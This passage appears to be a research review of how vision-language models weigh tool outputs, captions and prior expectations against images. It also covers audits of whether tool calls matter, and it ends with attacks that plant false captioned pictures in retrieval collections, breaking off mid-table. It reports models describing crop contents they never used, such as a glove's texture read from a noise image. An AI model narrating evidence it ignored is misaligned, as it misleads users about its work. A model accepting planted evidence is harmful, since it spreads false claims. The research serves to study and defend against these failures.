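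Instructions helped only a little, as they did in *ToolGate*. Asking the models to focus on the image raised accuracy with false text by four points for Qwen2-VL-7B and six for LLaVA-NeXT-7B. One model, Phi-3.5, relied more on the text when it came before the image in the prompt. Training helped much more than instructions. After LLaVA-NeXT-7B was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, which included true, false and irrelevant descriptions, its accuracy on photographs with false text rose from 28.7% to 71.3%. Its accuracy with true text fell from 92.3% to 87.6%, so it also relied less on correct text.

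Newer tests show that later models have the same problem. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) tested a range of open and commercial models with false text written to persuade, and their performance fell by more than 48.2% on average after a single round.

Some models favor the image over the text. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, paired images with captions that named something else, such as a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat". They asked four small open models either what was in the image or what the caption said. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision did much worse when asked about the caption, because they tended to name what was in the image instead. Qwen2.5-VL tended to give the caption's answer when asked about the image, but mainly on the CIFAR collections, whose pictures are tiny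 and hard to make out.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer a rule that covers both results. They asked questions for which a passage of text and an image supported different answers, and measured a model's preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. A value of 0 means the model is undecided, a positive value favors the text's answer, and a negative value favors the image's. The rule is

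s = βₜ × eₜ + βᵥ × eᵥ + π

where s is the final preference, eₜ is the evidence from the text when the model reads it alone, and eᵥ is the evidence from the image alone. The weights βₜ and βᵥ are fixed for a given model and set of questions, and π is the preference that the question creates before the model gets any evidence.

Suppose a passage has a strength of 4 and the photograph a strength of −2, and the question favors neither answer. If a model gives the text a weight of 0.6 and the image a weight of 1, the total is 0.6 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 0.4. This corresponds to a 60% probability for the text's answer, even though the model gives the image more weight.

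To test the rule, Barua and colleagues blurred the images and replaced words in the passages, using six levels of damage for each. They fitted the two weights on cases where at most one source was damaged, then predicted the cases where both were damaged. The rule explained 80% to 86% of the variation for three of four small open models, and 69% for the fourth. A simpler rule, in which the model follows whichever source is more convincing on its own, did much worse, so the models seem to blend the two sources.

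With undamaged text and images, the evidence from the text was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the evidence from the image, for every model and every set of questions. Barua and colleagues attribute this to the passage stating the answer outright, while the model has to work it out from the image. Qwen3.5-4B gave images more weight than text on all three sets of questions but still leaned toward the text on real-world scenes, where the text evidence was almost three times as strong.

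A detector's report is very strong text by this measure, since "no bicycle detected" answers the question directly. The rule differs from the calculation with the detector's miss rate because eₜ reflects how clearly the text implies an answer, regardless of how often its source is right. A model could follow the rule perfectly and still treat a detector that misses 22% of objects like one that misses almost none. This is an inference from Barua and colleagues' results, since they tested written passages and not tool outputs.

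The rule also suggests why instructions have so little effect. If an instruction changes the weights only somewhat, a sufficiently explicit sentence will still determine the answer. Making the text itself less definite should work better. A report such as "the detector found no bicycle; it misses about one in five" leaves open whether a bicycle is present, so the model would probably treat it as weaker evidence.

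### The image's answer is still available

A model that repeats a false sentence may have failed to recognize what the image shows, or it may have the right answer in its internal state and not use it. To distinguish these cases, Hua and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. The classifiers identified both the object in the image and the object in the caption with high accuracy, regardless of which one the model named. In the last layers, they also detected almost perfectly whether the image and caption agreed. The models often answered wrongly even though their activations encoded the conflict.

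This result is only suggestive, because a classifier can find information that the model itself never uses. Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, provide firmer evidence by changing the model. They chose photographs whose objects three open models had counted correctly, then asked the models to describe the objects but gave too high a number, such as "Describe the four waterlilies" for a picture of three. With two to four objects, the models followed the false number in roughly 20% to 40% of cases. With more than four, the rate rose toward 80% or 90%, and one model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

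The models were also less sure of their own counts when there were more objects. This fits the rule from Barua and colleagues that a model with a weak signal from the image will follow conflicting text that it would reject if the signal were strong. A counting tool could help most in crowded scenes, but those are also the scenes where a model is least likely to notice that the tool is wrong.

Rudman and colleagues then disabled between three and ten attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Depending on the model, the share of answers with the false number fell from 43–64% to 1–10%, and the share with the true number rose from 31–46% to 71–78%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect. The researchers did not retrain the models or give them a better picture, so the correct count must already have been available to the models.

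A request to describe four waterlilies is arguably also an instruction, so a model that describes four is partly doing as it was told. The denials in *ToolGate* are harder to explain this way, because a detector's report contains no such instruction and the question was only whether the object was visible.

### Conflict with what the model already believes

A model can disregard an image even when nobody has inserted a false sentence. If a photograph shows a blue banana, a model may say it is yellow because bananas usually are. In the rule from Barua and colleagues, an inserted sentence is eₜ, while an expectation like this one belongs to π. The two need separate treatment because a developer can remove or reword a tool's output but can't do that to what a model learned in training.

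Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, tested ten open models on 493 pictures of objects in unusual colors. Classifiers could read the color shown from the models' early layers about as well when the models answered wrongly as when they answered correctly. Success had a correlation of 0.85 with how much the last layer favored the color in the image over the expected one, but only 0.20 with the strength of the color signal in earlier layers. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the models detect the color but favor the expected one when they form the answer.

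Models usually favor the image in this kind of conflict, unlike in the case of the false detector report. In the same study, nine of the ten models favored the color in the picture in 75% to 96% of cases, and larger versions of the weaker models did better. InternVL2 improved from 58% with 8 billion parameters to 87% with 26 billion. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) describes a matching mechanism in three families of models. They produce the answer from the image by default, and produce the expected answer only if a few attention heads inject it.

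*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) extended this work to eleven open models and to odd scenes, such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder instead of the expected parrot. When the image and the expectation conflicted, the models followed the image in 64% to 82% of cases. They did so more often when the image was clear and when the expectation was weak, and the two effects added up independently. Together, these two factors explained only 3% to 10% of the differences between individual cases, which is too little to predict whether a model will misreport a particular photograph. Blur and noise also reduced reliance on the image in three commercial models from 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

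They found that cropping the picture to the unexpected object, a common technique, made eight of nine open models give the answer shown in the image less often, by as much as 13 points. Sharpening the object didn't help either. This fits the finding that the model already has the visual information, in which case a closer look adds little. The crop also removes the surroundings that might have made the object easier to accept. Crops did help in *GeoScope*, where the objects were too small or too numerous for the model to count reliably. A crop should therefore help when the model can't make out the details, and do little or some harm when it can but expects something else.

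Changes inside the model were only partly successful. When Vankadaru and DuTell amplified the heads that carry the image's answer, they corrected 12% to 33% of the cases in which the model had answered from expectation. Those heads are mostly in the second half of the network, whereas many of the heads that copied a false count in the waterlily experiment were in the very first layers. The comparison is loose because the two studies looked for heads with different functions, but it is another reason not to assume that a remedy for one kind of conflict will work for the other.

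A related experiment suggests that how well a model does on yes-or-no checks depends on whether the questions describe what the picture shows or a false alternative. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models sentences with a gap, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach", paired with a picture of women playing soccer while men play volleyball. When Gemma 3 4B filled the gap with the word it expected despite the picture, here "volleyball", it still correctly confirmed 93% of the time that the right activity or object was in the picture, and it passed the questions about who was doing what 88% of the time. But when the questions described the false alternative, such as whether the women were playing volleyball, it passed only 16% of the time. Three other models scored between 25% and 30% on these questions.

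A model that answers yes both when asked whether an image shows soccer and when asked whether it shows volleyball hasn't verified either. Asking about the alternative as well as the claim would reveal this, though it requires one more question.

An inserted sentence can also agree with the model's expectation. If a photograph shows a bicycle on a church roof and the detector reports no bicycle, both the report and the model's expectation about roofs contradict the image. Adding the terms of the rule would predict an even lower probability than for a bicycle at a railing. Barua and colleagues did not vary expectations separately from the evidence, so that prediction is untested. It matters for fact-checking because the photographs people want checked are often surprising.

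### Evidence about something else

A tool can also return a correct result that is irrelevant to the claim. Obviously irrelevant results do little harm to models' accuracy. When Deng and colleagues added random Wikipedia passages to their questions about photographs, the accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which false descriptions had badly misled, stayed at 79.4%. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

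Irrelevant passages did more harm when they resembled the question. The researchers searched for the passage whose words best matched the question, although it had nothing to do with the image. With these passages, when text and image led to different answers, Molmo-7B-D, another open model, gave the answer it would have given from the text alone more than 10% of the time. Search engines choose pages in much the same way, so the irrelevant pages that reach a fact-checking system also tend to resemble the question, which makes them more distracting.

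### Authenticity detectors as evidence

An authenticity detector's verdict is especially easy to mistake for a judgment about whether the caption is true. If a photograph is unedited, the output "real, 97% confidence" is correct even if the caption is false. But people also call true stories "real", so the system may treat that output as support for the caption.

*Fact or Fake?* measured how a detector's verdict on whether an image is fake affects a fact-checking system. In the first stage of the system, a multimodal model plans searches and other tool calls and gathers evidence about the text and the image separately. In the second, one language model writes arguments against the claim, another writes arguments for it, and a third reads the debate and judges the claim. The researchers ran the system with and without a detector's verdict and confidence score available to both stages as evidence.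 They also scored five detectors on their own, counting "fake" as a verdict that the claim is false.

The two test sets are MMFakeBench, where most false claims come from misleading text or a mismatch between text and image, and DGM4, which includes many photographs with swapped or altered faces. The table includes two of the five detectors.

| System | MMFakeBench accuracy | MMFakeBench F1 | DGM4 accuracy | DGM4 F1 |
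|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking system | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Same system with a detector's verdict | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| FatFormer alone | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| ProDet alone | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

On MMFakeBench, the five detectors' recall, averaged over true and false claims, was between 0.49 and 0.53, close to the 0.50 expected from random guessing. FatFormer's accuracy was 0.79, but it must have reached this by giving the more common answer nearly every time. ProDet must have given the less common answer nearly every time. On DGM4, no detector's average recall was above 0.50.

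With the detector's verdicts, the F1 scores fell from 0.81 to 0.74 and from 0.55 to 0.51. The verdicts were equally likely for true and false claims, so by Bayes' rule a careful reader would have ignored them, and the scores would not have changed.

The researchers attribute the loss to the mix of claims. Most false claims in MMFakeBench don't depend on visible editing, so detectors often return "real" for them, and the system then gives too little weight to the search results that contradict the caption. This would explain why the system accepted false claims, but not why it also rejected more of the true claims when it used the detector. False alarms may have caused those rejections, since the researchers note that FatFormer tends to flag genuine pictures with an unusual style.

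The failures the paper describes in detail are of a different type. In one, a face had been swapped into a photograph so smoothly that the detector classified it as real with high confidence. The system stopped examining the image early, both sides of the debate cited the detector, and the final verdict was that the claim was real. The detector's result was relevant but wrong, which makes this case closer to the false report in *ToolGate* than to a genuine photograph with a false caption. The paper doesn't separate these two causes, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from each.

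Other limits make the size of the effect uncertain. The paper doesn't name the detector whose verdicts went into the combined system. It also reports no error bars or repeated runs, so the drop of 0.04 on DGM4 could be partly chance. The researchers didn't run a control with a meaningless addition, such as a random verdict, which would show whether the loss came from the content of the verdicts or just from having another item to argue about. They also presented the verdict only as evidence from the start. The system might have done better with the verdict at the end, or with a note that the detector examines only the pixels.

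The paper also has an example in which the detector's output supported the correct verdict. The detector confidently reported that a clearly synthetic image was synthetic, and the system correctly rejected the claim. This is only one case, though, and the search results might have been enough without the detector. The paper mentions two earlier systems that use such detectors, MAFT and MDAM³, but cites no measured gain from either. The case for using authenticity detectors to check captions therefore rests more on reasoning than on measured results.

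A detector's verdict of "fake" can be more informative about a claim than a verdict of "real". Suppose half of all claims are true and come with genuine photographs, while one false claim in five uses an edited picture and the rest use genuine ones. If the detector flags half of the edited pictures and 5% of the genuine ones, it will return "real" for 95% of true claims and 86% of false ones, so a verdict of "real" should raise the probability that a claim is true only from 50% to 52%. It will return "fake" for 5% of true claims and 14% of false ones, which should raise the probability that the claim is false from 50% to 74%. A developer using such a detector could pass on only the "fake" verdicts. The advantage disappears when true stories also come with synthetic illustrations, and many of the supported images in EviScene were synthetic.

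## Audits of whether the evidence changes the answer

A model may answer more questions correctly with a tool than without one for reasons unrelated to the tool's output. The version with tools usually gets a different prompt and takes more steps, and its developers may have trained it on similar questions. Calling a tool can also make a model more confident in an answer it had already chosen. To find out whether the evidence matters, researchers have to change what the tool returns and see whether the answer changes.

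Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, ran such an audit on six open models that can crop and enlarge parts of a picture. A crop can bring out a small detail of the same image, but unlike a web search it can't supply an outside fact, such as the date of a photograph.

### Turning the tool off and returning random crops

In the first of three interventions, the researchers turned the tool off. They kept the model's weights and settings but replaced its system prompt with one that doesn't mention tools. In the second, they left the tool on but replaced every crop the model requested with a crop of the same shape from a random place in the picture. The table shows the results on V\*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs. The last column gives the share of random-crop runs that used all 12 permitted calls.

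| Model | No tools | Tools | Random crops | Reached call limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |

DeepEyes called its cropping tool about once per question, but its accuracy was practically the same with real crops, random crops or no crops. In one example, the question was what a glove was made of. Before cropping, DeepEyes generated text stating that gloves for handling food are often rubber and that it would zoom in to confirm this. The researchers returned random noise instead of the crop, and DeepEyes then described the glove's "smooth, pliable texture" and answered rubber.

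Thyme's scores look similar for a different reason. It made only 0.1 tool calls per question on V\*, so the researchers had few tool results to corrupt. It gained three points with tools and kept two of them when the crops were random. Those two points may have come from the change of prompt, or from chance, since they amount to only four questions.

Mini-o3's responses clearly depend on what its crops show. When a random crop didn't show the glove, the model tried another part of the picture. Its average number of tool calls rose from 2.1 to 9.1, and most runs ended without an answer, which counts as wrong. The 64-point drop in accuracy therefore greatly overstates how much the correct crops help. They add 5.5 points compared with using no tools.

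To separate wrong answers from missing ones, Wang and colleagues repeated the test and made each model answer when it ran out of calls. Accuracy rose to 36.6% for Mini-o3, 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 69.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B. All three models still scored well below their accuracy without tools, so losing useful crops can't be the whole explanation. The random crops must have misled the models, or the long series of failed calls made them worse at answering.

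Qwen3-VL-8B handled bad crops better when they were obviously bad. It scored 61.8% when plain black images replaced the crops, about twice its score with random crops. In the glove example, it described the black image as a technical problem and answered correctly from the original photograph. Similarly, Deng and colleagues found that irrelevant text does more harm when it resembles the question. Mini-o3 was an exception, scoring even lower with black images (13.6%) than with random crops.

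The benefit of real crops also depended on the questions. On VisualProbe, a harder visual search test, they added 21.3 points for Mini-o3 and 11.7 for Qwen3-VL-8B, but still did not help DeepEyes. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, a broader set of questions about real scenes, they lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 3.7 points.

### Visual Evidence Gain

Replacing every crop also changes what the model does next, so the third intervention replaces a single crop and keeps everything before it the same. Let g be the probability that the model gives to the correct option minus the probability that it gives to the strongest wrong option. The researchers measure g before the call, after the real crop, and after a random crop. Visual Evidence Gain, or VEG, is

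VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_random − g_before)

which simplifies to g_real − g_random. The researchers average each value over three random crops.

Suppose the question is how many bicycles lean on a railing, and the answer is three. Before the tool call, the model gives "three" a probability of 0.50 and "four" a probability of 0.30, so g is 0.20. After the real crop, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.10, so g is 0.70. After a random crop, they are 0.65 and 0.20, so g is 0.45. The real crop raises g by 0.50, but 0.25 of that comes from making a call at all, since a random crop raises g by that much, so the VEG is 0.25.

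Most of the apparent gain from a crop can be unrelated to what the crop shows. On V\*, DeepEyes's g rose by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after a random one, so about 87% of the apparent gain didn't depend on the crop's contents. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the rises were 0.200 and 0.001, so almost all of the gain came from the crop's contents.

Mini-o3's average VEG (0.063) was only slightly higher than DeepEyes's (0.053), although the two models reacted very differently to random crops. But 81% of DeepEyes's calls had a VEG within 0.01 of zero, compared with 29% of Mini-o3's. Many of Mini-o3's calls made a difference, but some did harm. Later calls also helped less, with average VEG falling from 0.104 on the first call to 0.011 from the fourth call onward.

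Qwen3-VL-8B made 64% of its calls when g was already above 0.95, which left almost nothing to gain. Its other calls had an average VEG of 0.55. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, however, its average VEG was −0.20, which means the real crops left it further from the correct answer than random ones would have.

### Which runs produce the gain

Wang and colleagues then sorted the runs into four groups. In the first, the model never calls the tool. In "calling without looking", either g is above 0.95 before the first call or no crop has a VEG of at least 0.01. In "looking without planning", at least one crop helps, but the model keeps calling after g has passed 0.95 or uses up its calls. The remaining runs are "calibrated". This table gives each group's share of runs on V\* and the accuracy gained from tools in percentage points.

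| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated | Total gain | Gain from calibrated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% | 5.5 | 3.3 |

In the two Qwen models, about a fifth to a quarter of the runs produced most or all of the gain. The researchers call this the illusion of visual tool use, because a higher average score makes it seem that the tool helps throughout.

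The group definitions partly explain the concentration. VEG measures movement toward the correct answer, so a run counts as calibrated only if a crop helped. If a model examines a crop closely but is misled by it, VEG is negative and the run is labelled "calling without looking". The label is therefore too harsh for some runs, though other evidence supports it for many. In about 58% of the runs with this label, the model had already written its final answer before the first call, compared with 28% of calibrated runs.

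The researchers suggest that the problem comes from training. Developers often reward a model only for the final answer, so a useful crop and a pointless one earn the same reward if the answer is right. The researchers haven't tested this explanation by training models that differ only in the reward.

The measurements also cover only cropping, and they cover only open models because VEG requires probabilities that most commercial models don't provide. Researchers could test other tools in a similar way, by replacing a text reader's output with text from another part of the picture or by shifting a detector's boxes. For reverse image search, they could replace a page that dates a photograph to 2019 with a page about a different photograph. The results for reverse image search could be quite different. DeepEyes does well without its crops because the full picture usually contains the answer,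 but a photograph often doesn't show when it was taken.

### What 15,782 tool calls changed

Liu and colleagues, who also wrote the false detector reports described earlier, audited a wider range of tools in *ToolGate*. As in their study of real tool errors, they gave Qwen3-VL-30B six tools and compared the model's best answer before and after each tool call on five test sets.

Of the 15,782 tool calls, 11.8% (about 1,860) turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 9.9% (about 1,560) turned a right answer into a wrong one. The other 78.3% did neither. The net gain was about two correct answers per 100 calls.

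These figures describe only immediate effects. A tool call that finds a station sign may change nothing until the model reads the sign two steps later. The audit also did not compare the tools' outputs with random ones, so some of the changes may have come from simply calling a tool, as most of DeepEyes's gain in g did.

### Predicting whether a call is worth making

If most calls change nothing and almost as many do harm as good, it should be possible to skip a lot of them cheaply. ToolGate is a small program that checks each call before the tool runs. In principle, it should estimate the call's value of information:

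VoI = P(final answer correct if the tool runs) − P(final answer correct if it doesn't)

For example, if a model would be right 80% of the time with a detector and 78% without it, the value of calling the detector is 0.02, and the call may not be worth making. But each recorded run shows the outcome either with the detector or without it, not both.

Liu and colleagues therefore train the program on a substitute. They label a call as worth making if the model's answer was incorrect before the call and correct after it, and the final answer was also correct. Otherwise, they label it as not worth making. This strict rule excludes calls that help only later and calls that confirm an answer there was good reason to doubt.

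The program then works as follows:

1. It collects the question, the model's reasoning so far, the earlier calls with their results, and the proposed call. It doesn't see the picture.
2. A small language model converts this text into 384 numbers.
3. The program adds nine more numbers, which record how many steps the model has taken, whether this is its first call, whether it has used the same tool before, and which of the six tools it wants.
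4. Logistic regression combines all 393 numbers into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)), where x is the list of numbers and w and b are weights learned from the labeled calls.
5. If p is at least 0.5, the tool runs. Otherwise the model gets a message that the call was skipped.

The predictions aren't very accurate. Given one call worth making and one that isn't, the program scores the first higher about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The program still saved a lot of computation. The accuracy below is the average over the five test sets, and token use is relative to running every call.

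| Model | Controller's training data | Accuracy | Cost | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | No controller | 70.83% | 100% | 2.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Other collections | 71.15% | 64% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Same collections | 72.48% | 67% | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | No controller | 75.22% | 100% | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Other collections | 75.30% | 69% | 0.20 |

The accuracy gain of 1.65 points in the third row is hard to interpret because the controller seems to have learned from many of the questions on which it was later tested. Its training runs came from 191 questions in V\*, 800 in HR-Bench 8K and 1,919 in MME-RealWorld-Lite, which are the full sizes of the three test sets. The same kind of training lowered the larger model's accuracy to 73.90%. The rows for other collections are more reliable and show a saving of about a third with no loss of accuracy.

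The larger model hardly needed its tools for these questions. With a stricter cut-off of 0.7, it made only one call per 20 questions and lost less than a point of accuracy. A controller can safely block almost all tool calls when the answers are visible in the picture. But if the model has to check a claim that a photograph dates from May 2026, it can only guess without a search.

Much of what the controller learned was which tools were unreliable. A version given only the proposed tool's name reached 72.14% with Qwen3-VL-30B, nearly as high as the full version trained on the same collections, though it saved less.

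Asking the model to judge for itself when to call tools worked badly. When the prompt told it to report whether each call would be worthwhile, it made 5.88 calls per question and accuracy fell to 60.0%. Telling it to use tools sparingly reduced calls only to 2.40 per question and lowered accuracy by a percentage point.

### Judging each returned image

ToolGate decides before the tool runs, whereas *FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) checks the result afterward. Each time the main model produces a crop or another edited image, a second copy of the same model receives only that image and the question, and judges whether the image shows what the question asks about. If it does, the main model gets the image and the verdict. If not, the main model gets only the verdict and the reason, for example that the crop missed the glove the question asked about.

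FaithEyes also uses these verdicts in training. Part of the reward is

1 − (failed calls + unhelpful calls) / all calls

so a run with four calls, one of which failed and one of which missed its target, earns 0.5. DeepEyes's training had rewarded calls only when the final answer was right. When the FaithEyes researchers tried that condition, their model wrote more and more broken code and eventually stopped using tools, so they dropped it.

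To measure the effect, they took the runs that ended in a correct answer and had a much larger model check whether at least one returned image was helpful. On HR-Bench 8K, which has very large photographs, 53.1% of these runs had a helpful image, compared with 4.6% for a version trained without the verdicts in either role. Average accuracy on V\* and the two HR-Bench sets rose only from 76.1% to 79.4%. Many of the correct answers therefore cannot have depended on a helpful crop, which agrees with the audit of DeepEyes.

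FaithEyes also used 54% fewer tokens on HR-Bench 8K than CodeV, a similar system, mainly because it made fewer calls and discarded useless images. However, an image counts as "helpful" if it shows the right object, even though the model might have given the same answer without it. Only a test like VEG could show whether the image changed the answer.

### Training a model to hold back

In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) train a model called Metis to call tools less often. Metis can search the web and run code, including code that crops images. Other developers had subtracted a penalty for each call from the reward for a correct answer. A large penalty discourages calls the model needs, while a small one has little effect because the difference in reward between right and wrong answers is much larger. A wrong answer with no calls can also earn about as much reward as a right answer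 with many.

Metis instead has two separate training signals. The first rewards correct answers, and the second compares only the correct attempts at the same question, giving each a score of 1/(T + 1), where T is the number of tool calls. Three correct attempts with zero, one and three calls would score 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so training favors the attempt with no calls. The second signal is off when fewer than two attempts are correct, so the model learns to answer correctly before it learns to make fewer calls.

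In the paper's main comparison, tool use fell from 98% with ordinary training to 2% with Metis, and accuracy rose. Metis scored 91.1% on V\* and 82.0% on HR-Bench 8K, compared with 88.7% and 79.2% after ordinary training on the same data. Giving the second signal a third more weight lowered the V\* score to 87.4%. That drop is only about seven questions, but accuracy also fell on the other four test sets.

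This method could reward guessing when applied to fact-checking. If a claim can only be true or false, a model that guesses will be right about half the time. A correct guess made without a search would earn a higher efficiency score than a correct verdict based on a search. A developer could avoid this by also requiring sufficient evidence, as EviScene does in its scoring.

### Training the choice of tool

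Metis learns to call tools less often, whereas *ToolVision* (Mao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to call a tool when it needs one and to choose the right one. The training starts with examples of tool use that a model of its size can follow. A stronger model may crop accurately just by writing coordinates, but a small model that copies this will often miss the object. To select examples, the researchers have eight models of different sizes try to answer the question after each step, and they drop attempts that stop making the answer easier to find.

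They then test which questions need tools. The model tries each question 16 times without tools. If it is right at most eight times, it gets eight more tries in which tools are optional. Successful tool use on a question gets the full bonus if at least two of these tries are right with a tool and at most one is right without. If exactly one try is right with a tool, the bonus is smaller. There is no bonus for questions that the model usually gets right without tools.

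The bonus has to depend on the question. With no bonus, the model stopped using tools during training. With the same bonus for every question, it did worse than ToolVision on all nine test sets, scoring 50.6% compared with 68.7% on the Chinese version of MME-RealWorld. It also made more pointless tool calls, such as displaying the same picture again.

The trained model chose sensible tools, using the counting tool on every question in FSC-147, a set of crowded photographs, and the text reader on 84% of questions in a text-reading test. Its average counting error on FSC-147 fell from 44.7 objects to 11.6. That improvement very likely depends on the tool's output, since the tool is built for counting, which the model does badly.

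The table compares the three trained systems with the models from which they started.

| System | Starting model | V\*, before | V\*, after | HR-Bench 8K, before | HR-Bench 8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithEyes | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.0% | 87.4% | 63.6% | 72.9% |
| FaithEyes | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 86.4% | 89.9% | 74.6% | 78.5% |
| Metis | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 86.4% | 91.1% | 74.6% | 82.0% |
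| ToolVision | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 77.5% | 85.9% | 68.1% | 75.9% |

All three systems improved, but they differ widely in how often they use tools. Metis learned to skip most tool calls, while ToolVision used an object-finding tool on 72% of V\* questions. The scores alone are therefore weak evidence of how much any of these systems relies on its tools.

### Why runs with tools fail

All the audits and training methods above use open models, whose tools mostly look again at the same image. *OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with a wider set of tools, including web search and reverse image search. On 22 test sets, the tools raised the average score of Qwen3-VL-8B from 34.2 to 45.4, and that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 60.3 to 70.2. GPT-6 Astra improved on every set, and its average gain was largest, at about 15 points, on the sets that require searching,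 as one would expect if outside facts matter more than another look at the image.

Extra computation doesn't explain these gains. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, scored 48.0 without tools at its highest reasoning setting. With tools, it scored 56.5 at a medium setting for less than a third of the cost in model tokens, not counting the cost of running the tools.

Zhou and colleagues collected 9,893 failed runs by Qwen3-VL-8B to find out what still went wrong. Another model, Kimi K3, classified each run by its main cause of failure. Its classifications matched human judgments on 92% of a sample of 100. The table gives percentages for six of the 22 sets, and the last row is calculated from all 22.

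| Test set | Tool not called | Output wrong | Output unusable or ignored | Reasoning error | Faulty question or answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountQA (counting) | 32 | 53 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| FSC-147 (crowded scenes) | 9 | 89 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| MMSearch-Plus (web search) | 62 | 13 | 4 | 20 | 1 |
| FVQA (facts about images) | 38 | 21 | 5 | 21 | 15 |
| HallusionBench (illusions and misleading questions) | 38 | 9 | 4 | 41 | 8 |
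| V\* | 38 | 22 | 6 | 34 | 0 |
| All 22 sets | 34 | 29 | 5 | 27 | 6 |

About a third of the failures happened because the model never called a tool that could have helped. Wrong tool output was the main problem in counting, especially in pictures with more than 25 objects, where the detector missed or merged some objects. The model ignored or couldn't use correct tool output in only about one failure in 20.

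That last figure and the audit by Wang, Peng and colleagues, in which most of DeepEyes's crops made no difference, seem to conflict because the two studies count different things. Kimi K3 read only failed runs, while many of DeepEyes's unnecessary crops were in runs that ended correctly. Kimi K3 also judged from what the model wrote, which can't show whether the evidence mattered. DeepEyes, for example, described the texture of a glove after receiving an image of noise.

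OpenVLHarness also presents tool output in a readable form, such as a picture with labeled outlines instead of raw numbers. When Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B the tools without this formatting, its average score on six general question sets fell from 58.0 with no tools to 52.4. Readable output brought the score back to 56.1, and letting the model reuse earlier results raised it to 59.8. Unusable output probably causes more failures in less careful systems.

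The best fix depended on what had caused the failures. On ERQA, a set of questions about robots and physical scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B had failed mostly by not calling tools. Better instructions raised its score by 4.1 points, while new tools added only 0.2. On SparBench, a test of spatial reasoning, the runs had lacked suitable tools for measuring distances. Adding new ones raised the score by 8.2 points, while better instructions slightly lowered it.

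Metis and ToolGate reduce tool calls, which makes sense on V\* and HR-Bench, where most calls change nothing. On MMSearch-Plus, however, 62% of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures came from a call it didn't make. Checking where and when someone took a photograph is much more like MMSearch-Plus than like V\*, so a fact-checking system trained to make fewer calls could easily skip the searches it needs most.

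## Attacks that plant false evidence

Anyone who can add entries to the collection a system searches can try to mislead the system, for instance by adding a page that falsely dates the bicycle photograph to May 2026. The attacker doesn't have to change the model or the user's question.

The attack has to succeed at two separate steps. The search has to return the planted entry, and the model then has to accept it. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned-MRAG*, write these conditions as

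similarity(Q, P) > similarity(Q, D)

model(Q, P) = A

where Q is the question, P the planted entry, D any genuine entry in the collection, and A the answer the attacker wants. Researchers measure the two steps separately, because a model may reject an entry that the search ranks first.

Most tests with images use question answering instead of fact-checking. A search program converts the question and every captioned picture in a fixed collection into lists of numbers, then returns the captioned pictures whose numbers are closest to the question's. A multimodal model then answers the question using those pictures and captions.

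### One false entry per question

Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MM-POISONRAG*, planted one captioned picture for each question in two test sets, MultimodalQA and WebQA. They kept only the questions that both answering models, LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat, got wrong without evidence, which left 125 from MultimodalQA and 1,261 from WebQA. The collections they planted the pictures in otherwise consisted of the pictures that go with the questions, so they probably held only hundreds or thousands of entries.

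In the weaker version of the attack, the attacker knew the questions but nothing about the models. In the stronger version, the attacker also had full access to CLIP, the search program, and used that access to make the planted picture rank higher. These are the results with LLaVA.

| Test set and attacker | Genuine entries returned | Planted entries returned | Correct answers | Attacker's answers |
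|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA, no attack | 83.2% | – | 59.2% | – |
| MultimodalQA, no access | 53.6% | 36.0% | 41.6% | 22.4% |
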